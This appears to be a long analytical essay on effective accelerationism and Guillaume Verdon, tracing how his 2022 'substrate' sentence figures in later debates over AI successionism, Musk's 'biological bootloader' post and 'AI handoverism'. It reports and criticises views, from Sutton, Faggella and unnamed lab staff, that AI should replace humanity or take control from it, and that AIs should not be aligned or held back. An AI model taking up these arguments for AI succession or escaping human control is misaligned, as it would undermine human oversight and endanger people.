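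Leahy said that he cared about the stewardship of technology in general, and that fifty years earlier he would have worried about nuclear weapons. His case against acceleration did not depend on Verdon's values, or even on AI. He said that a civilisation that keeps rolling dice, with no plan to stop or to remove the bad faces, will eventually "roll death". As an illustration, if each powerful new technology had a 1 per cent chance of ending everything, the chance of surviving 100 of them would be about 37 per cent, and the chance of surviving 500 would be below 1 per cent. The conclusion depends on the risk staying the same. If it halved with each new technology, the total risk would never exceed 2 per cent.

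Verdon agreed that policy and better institutions had their place, but thought it was far too early for them. When Leahy asked how anyone would know the right time, Verdon gave no criterion. Commenters compared Leahy's dice to Nick Bostrom's metaphor of an urn from which humanity draws inventions and may one day draw a black marble that destroys it. The founders of e/acc knew the argument. In the March 2023 discussion, Bayeslord said the movement began partly out of alarm at the remedy in Bostrom's paper, which Bayeslord summarised as a global panopticon and a world government.

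None of this concerns what minds are made of. The review and its comments reproduce some of the exchanges, partly from a machine transcript, and Leahy does not quote the substrate sentence in any of them. MLST's list of chapters has no entry on the subject either. Leahy seems to have come closest to the successionism charge with a jibe about a "Fisher-Price Nick Land". A commenter explained that Land had accepted the death of all humans as good, while Verdon "wouldn't even look" at where his philosophy led.

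Leahy also shares some of Verdon's picture of life. In MLST's *Connor Leahy* (2024), which collects footage from the day of the debate, he describes life as a process that "rides entropy". He separates moral questions into questions of knowledge, decision and taste. On this division, the forecast that intelligence will leave biology is a question of knowledge, and neutrality about the substrate is closer to taste. Leahy objected mostly to the call to hasten the change, which is a decision.

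### Modest claims and strong ones

Mowshowitz felt he had heard more than one Jezos in the debate. The first made reasonable claims, agreed with him on much of how the world works, and was someone he could happily work with. The second made far stronger claims, then retreated to a modest position as if that were all e/acc had ever meant, sometimes switching back and forth several times. Mowshowitz called this bait and switch. A third Jezos, abusive and combative, did not appear in the debate but kept posting on Twitter.

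Someone can easily make the same move with the 2022 passage by defending the sentence about the substrate when a critic attacks the lines after it. Verdon did something similar with Fridman when he called the process good and later claimed only to describe it. This makes his position hard to determine, but it does not show that he really believes the stronger version.

Verdon complained afterwards that Leahy had been grandstanding. Mowshowitz conceded that a few of Leahy's questions resembled traps, but thought they had a clear purpose. He also thought Verdon's views needed more examination because Leahy's were already well known. Leahy later explained his method in a statement that a reader posted under the LessWrong review. Before arguing about whether AGI is dangerous, he asks whether people should publish its code if it *were* dangerous. If someone says yes, he sees no point in discussing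 the danger, because it would not change their mind. The method is sound, but it leaves little time for anything else when a yes-or-no question takes twenty minutes to answer, as Leahy complained. One commenter thought Verdon had won despite making poor arguments.

### Accelerationists and zealots

*The Compendium*, by Leahy, Alfour and colleagues, argues that AGI could cause human extinction without any malice, because people could not control systems "indifferent to our fate". In late 2024, in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*, Leahy divided the people trying to build AGI into five overlapping groups by motive. Utopists, among whom he counts Anthropic and many people at OpenAI, believe they must build it first to bring about a good world. Big technology companies want power, and opportunists want money and power. Accelerationists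 are "basic libertarians" who think technology is always good. Zealots believe AI will replace humanity and are glad of it.

Leahy calls the zealots a relatively small group. He names Google co-founder Larry Page, who he says called Elon Musk a speciesist, and the AI scientists Richard Sutton and Jürgen Schmidhuber, but not Verdon.

This division weakens the charge against e/acc as a whole. Leahy is about as hostile a critic as the movement could have, yet he attributes the wish for replacement to other people and accuses accelerationists of a mistake about technology. The 2022 notes ascribe posthumanism to only part of the movement, and Mowshowitz's rough figure of 15 per cent also supports a narrower charge. But an accelerationist can also be a zealot, so the charge has to be established for each person individually, and the notes make Verdon the obvious person to ask about.

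Leahy does not think the division makes accelerationists harmless. He thinks most bad things happen for systemic reasons, and that people who join a race to AGI may be acting rationally and still be about to kill everyone. He says the big technology companies, which care more about power than ideology, now drive the race and are more dangerous than the utopists.

Leahy also has an objection that would hold even if humanity's successors were conscious and kind. When the host asked whether anyone should ever build AGI, he said that the decision belongs to humanity as a whole, and that it is evil, or close to it, for one person to impose it on everyone else. In both the debate and the Fridman interview, Verdon said that people who want no part in acceleration could go and live in the woods without technology. But they could do so only until the growing economy around them had a use for the land.

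## 2025 and 2026: the sentence in the argument over AI successors

The people Leahy called zealots reached a wider public in October 2025, when the author David A. Price wrote about them in the Wall Street Journal and named them the "cheerful apocalyptics". Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* summarizes their view as the belief that people should create AI life whatever the consequences, even if it goes on to eliminate them. Critics accuse e/acc of the same belief, so it helps to look at someone who states it openly.

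The Jacobin cover story *Can Humanity Survive AI* quotes Richard Sutton, a former Google DeepMind scientist and a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains AI by reward. In a 2015 talk, he asked his listeners to suppose that "everything fails" and AI kills everyone, then asked whether it was "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". In 2023, he said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession".

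In 2022, Jezos and Bayeslord told readers not to fear evolutionary forks, but they did not mention human extinction or advise anyone to tolerate it. Sutton's 2015 question is milder than it sounds, because he treats the death of everyone as a failure and asks only how bad it would be. His 2023 advice not to resist goes further, because people who follow it give up their main means of surviving.

Larry Page's position is harder to establish because it is reported second-hand. In the usual story, which Vox dates to 2015, the Google co-founder called Elon Musk a "speciesist", someone prejudiced in favour of their own species, because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. *Can Humanity Survive AI* adds that Page reportedly dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness from AI as "sentimental nonsense". Page's accusation resembles the e/acc sentence but is much stronger, because someone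 who thinks a machine's life matters as much as a human's can still resist a machine that tries to kill them, as they would a human attacker.

### Vox shortens the quotation

In *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 28 May 2026), Sigal Samuel groups e/acc with AI successionists, defined as people who think AI is humanity's rightful heir. Successionists, in Samuel's account, believe AIs could become our moral superiors, so it is wrong to hold them down or even to align them with human values. They think people should hand the world over to AIs, even "if that means we go extinct."

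Samuel had met successionists in September 2025 at a symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences. Its organiser, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, hopes for what he calls a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond humans that we would want it to replace us. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said that AI should remain a tool, Faggella told him that most people in the room disagreed. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were among the guests.

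Faggella argued that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame, and humanity to the torch that carries it for now. He suggested that if AI could carry the flame much further and have better experiences than any of ours, we should let it. This argument supports making conscious AIs, but he needs a further reason for letting them take our place, because we could create them and continue to exist.

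A LessWrong essay, *alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, makes a similar point with an imaginary forest. Its trees grow handholds for climbers and bear peaches and walnuts, it has no ticks or mosquitoes, and its bears never attack anyone. The author would love such a forest to exist, but would not want it to replace every existing forest.

The guests disagreed. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told Samuel that AI should work out how to merge with humans, and that people should then "take it off the leash", though only a select group would make it through the change. A researcher from a large AI company did not mind if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human writing, so the human spirit would live on. Samuel notes that some guests were transhumanists, who hope to keep some version of humanity going, and others were posthumanists, who want descendants that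 leave humanity behind.

Samuel presents e/acc as the movement that amplified the successionist vision. She reports that Verdon calls e/acc a "meta-religion" of faith in the universe's drive towards intelligence, and explains that on this view the best thing people can do is develop AI as fast as possible, "even at the expense of humanity". She then immediately quotes the 2022 sentence, apparently as evidence, crediting it to Verdon alone and ending it at "substrate". Because American style puts the full stop inside the quotation marks, a reader cannot tell that the original sentence continues.

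The missing words are "for intelligence and life, in contrast to transhumanism". The first four make it plain that the sentence is about the material that minds and living things run on. When they are cut and the sentence comes straight after a remark about humanity's expense, "the biological substrate" can easily sound like a cold name for people.

Cutting the contrast with transhumanism weakens Samuel's own case. If transhumanists want to keep some version of humanity, as the article explains, then a movement that defines itself against them is at least less attached to that aim. The next line of the notes, in which Verdon counts himself among the posthumanists, would have been even better evidence. So the cut does not make the sentence seem more accepting of human replacement than it is. Samuel's own phrase "even at the expense of humanity" is misleading, because it has no equivalent in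 either the full sentence or the shortened one.

Leaving out Bayeslord matters less, because Verdon signed the notes and is the posthumanist they name. But the omission makes a joint statement about a movement look like one founder's personal admission.

Samuel then lists "tech heavyweights" who have come on board, including Marc Andreessen, Garry Tan and Sam Altman. The evidence is thin, consisting of Andreessen's tribute, Tan's profile, Tan's investment in Extropic, and a post in which Altman told Verdon that "you cannot outaccelerate me". None of this commits them to handing the world over to AI. Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin* puts Andreessen in a camp that expects AI to bring a golden age rather than kill everyone, and that worries mainly about regulation.

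### Torres objects to the label

Émile Torres, who had attacked the second half of the sentence in 2023, thought Vox's label let too many people escape criticism. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, published on 6 October, Torres (2026) argues that many people in Silicon Valley reject AI successors but still want our species to give way to posthumans. They want these posthumans to be extensions of themselves, created by merging with machines or uploading their minds. An AI successionist, by contrast, would accept new machines with no human ancestry, which would displace us "like an invasive species let loose on an island".

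The technology investor Peter Thiel shows the kind of attitude that worries Torres. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) recounts an interview in which the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated at length before saying yes, then explained that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. The people who survived might not be recognisable to us.

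Torres divides the programme into two steps. People first create or become a new posthuman species, which then replaces humanity. Someone who accepts the first step but rejects the second holds what Torres calls the "coexistence view". Torres considers this view hopeless because ordinary humans would be useless to the posthumans while using resources the posthumans wanted.

This is a serious worry, but it is a forecast, and people who doubt it do not secretly want the outcome. One of Torres's examples is Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has written that digital human minds might one day help humanity transcend its physical limits. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out. Calling him a supporter of extinction anyway repeats Palladium's 2023 mistake of treating a predicted result as an aim.

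Torres's distinction is still useful for reading the 2022 sentence because it depends on whether future minds descend from humans. Vox's version of the sentence omits the contrast with transhumanism, the only part of the original relevant to that question.

### Musk's bootloader

On 5 October 2026, the day before Torres's article appeared, Elon Musk set off a similar dispute by writing that "Propagating super intelligence to the stars" is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and then gives way to it. Musk had used the comparison before. As Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recalls, he tweeted in August 2014 that he hoped "we're not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence.

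Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, collects some of the reactions. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called the post terrifying and took it to mean that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines. Geoffrey Miller thought Musk had torn off his mask. Dean Ball of OpenAI read him as claiming that humanity is building a successor species. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, took Musk to mean that serving as the bootloader is a good fate for humanity. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) was more cautious and reported that he had recast his old warning while still voicing concern about AI safety.

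In 2014 Musk hoped that humanity was more than a bootloader, and now he was describing how a bootloader could succeed. But he did not say what happens to it afterwards. On an ordinary computer, the bootloader stays in storage and runs again at the next start, although it does not control what the machine does in between. If Musk meant the comparison that closely, which he may not have, it fits a loss of control better than extinction.

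His next long interview, with his biographer Walter Isaacson, supports that reading. It was broadcast on 20 October, and the Chinese site 虎嗅网 published translated excerpts in *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026). In the translation, Musk says that humans cannot expect to stay in charge of a vastly superior intelligence, which would treat them as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without ruling them. He hopes that a curious AI would see human civilisation as worth preserving. The translation may have altered his wording, but humans survive in the comparison.

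Musk's post and the e/acc sentence are both so short that readers can fill in for themselves what happens to people. The post offers more clues, though, because Musk assigns humanity a purpose outside itself, the spread of superintelligence, while Jezos and Bayeslord assign it no role in their sentence.

By the end of 2026 critics had a separate word for humanity giving up control to AI without dying out. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) defines "AI handoverism" as the belief that humanity should hand control to an all-powerful AI, which would then decide the future of our species. Williams describes the view as mainstream among effective altruists and cites the writer Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports it. Amodei had rejected the idea in late November.

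Some of this support is resigned. An employee of a large AI lab told Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, that he did not prefer rule by a hopefully benevolent AI, but that he saw no other option after superintelligence and feared AI rule less than everyone dying. The people now accused of wanting to hand over the world therefore include many of e/acc's oldest opponents.

### Verdon in 2026

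In mid-2026, the physicist Steve Hsu interviewed Verdon in Berkeley for Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism* and a documentary called *Machine God*. Verdon spoke at length about the future of humans but did not mention AI successionism, and neither he nor Bayeslord seems to have responded directly to the label since. But Hsu, a sympathetic host, put the main objection to him, saying that some people are wedded to "this ape body" and that if humans go away, nothing better that comes along can compensate them.

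Verdon replied that he understood people's evolved wish to pass on their genes and ideas, but that they also had to step back and look at the whole. He said that all lifelike matter is rare and precious, and that the world needs a "substrate-agnostic morality". He wanted to align machines with people and also human culture with the persistence of machines, and then asked Hsu what the question had been.

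His answer restates the neutrality of 2022 and doesn't settle whether losing humans would matter. Samuel's article includes a good reply, which is that value is always value *to* someone and "we're valuable to us". That reply is limited, because conscious AIs would presumably be valuable to themselves too, but it explains why people need not give up their attachment to humanity just because the universe is indifferent.

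Hsu tried again, and this time Verdon answered with his slogan, "accelerate or die". Earlier in the Manifold transcript, he had set out the options he saw. People who remained biological and static would "progressively become low fitness and die out". Others could change their biology quickly, perhaps with guidance from AI, or merge with machines through wearables and implants. There would also be purely synthetic minds with no tie to humans. He expected all of this to happen whatever anyone did, and said he was "at peace with all these paths".

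He now accepts that humans who refuse to change will disappear, which is more than he conceded to Fridman in 2023, when he spoke of people being diluted. He seems to imagine a gradual process, since he told Hsu that those who do not accelerate "just get faded out", and he wants to avoid unnecessary suffering along the way. He also does not want AI to have the world to itself, and hoped for a "symbiotic outcome" in which neither side lives off the other. He fits Samuel's definition poorly, because he wants alignment and does not call for a handover. He comes closer to Torres's, because he expects changed humans and machines to outlast the species as it is now.

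He also spoke more warmly of biology than his reputation suggests. He called the biological substrate "totally underexplored" and pointed out that a brilliant human brain runs on 20 watts, while he guessed that a leading AI model might need something like a megawatt, 50,000 times as much. He liked the idea of engineering people for life on Mars instead of letting vast numbers be born there and die until a few proved fit. "If you believe in the biological substrate, then accelerate it," he said. He could be curious about what biology can do without having any allegiance to it, and this remark is good evidence that the 2022 sentence expressed indifference to biology, not hostility.

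One of the interviewers asked whether he would upload himself. He said "Absolutely", because he thinks an accurate enough simulation of a brain would capture the person, though nobody knows how accurate it would have to be. He was not counting on being uploaded and still felt no need to live forever.

Verdon's remarks about value are more troubling for his defenders, who in 2023 relied on his concern for consciousness. He now recalled asking rationalists "What is suffering?", because physics has no objective quantity of that name. He described pleasure and pain as noisy signals of whether a creature is likely to persist, preferred to measure progress by the capture of free energy, and called more intelligence for civilisation "the ultimate good". If progress is measured by energy capture, a world of machines without consciousness would count as progress if it captured enough energy. Verdon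 may not accept this conclusion, since he also wants to spare people needless suffering and expects a serious debate about whether machines are conscious. But he did not explain how his measure would rule it out.

He also gave a fuller account of how the 2022 notes were written. He and several others wrote the first e/acc post after a long live discussion on Twitter. He then wrote "a proper manifesto" with Bayeslord during what he expected to be his last two weeks of holiday before founding Extropic, so he was about to start a hardware company when he recommended working on technologies to move intelligence out of biology. He described Beff Jezos as an "instrumental character" who took the position furthest from the prevailing one to shift opinion. That is a reason to discount some of the tweets, but he did not say the same about the manifesto.

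### What is left of the movement

E/acc still has an active founder, well-placed sympathisers and a recognisable name. In April 2026 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) posted *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*, in which Verdon debated Vitalik Buterin, the founder of Ethereum, about whether anyone can or should steer AI. Verdon told Manifold that founders in San Francisco lean towards e/acc and Berkeley leans the other way. He also said that Musk had preached "e/acc gospel" when pitching SpaceX's plans for computing in orbit.

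He also claims a political victory. "We won, right? At least for now," he said of the campaign against regulating AI, though he thought the trend might be reversing. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and others also lobbied against regulation. His demands have become more definite since 2022. He wants open-source AI, personal AIs that their users own, and a right to computing power modelled on the Second Amendment, so that no government or company can use a single dominant AI to control everyone else. He now accepts that some central governance may be needed, but wants no AI regulation for the time being.

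People can support most of that without any view about the biological substrate. But Verdon has not dropped the philosophy. He plans to formalise it in peer-reviewed papers with colleagues from neuroscientist Karl Friston's circle, and he still compares critics who find him not human-centred enough to people yelling at Galileo. He says he regularly gets messages from former doomers who have started companies instead of joining AI safety labs.
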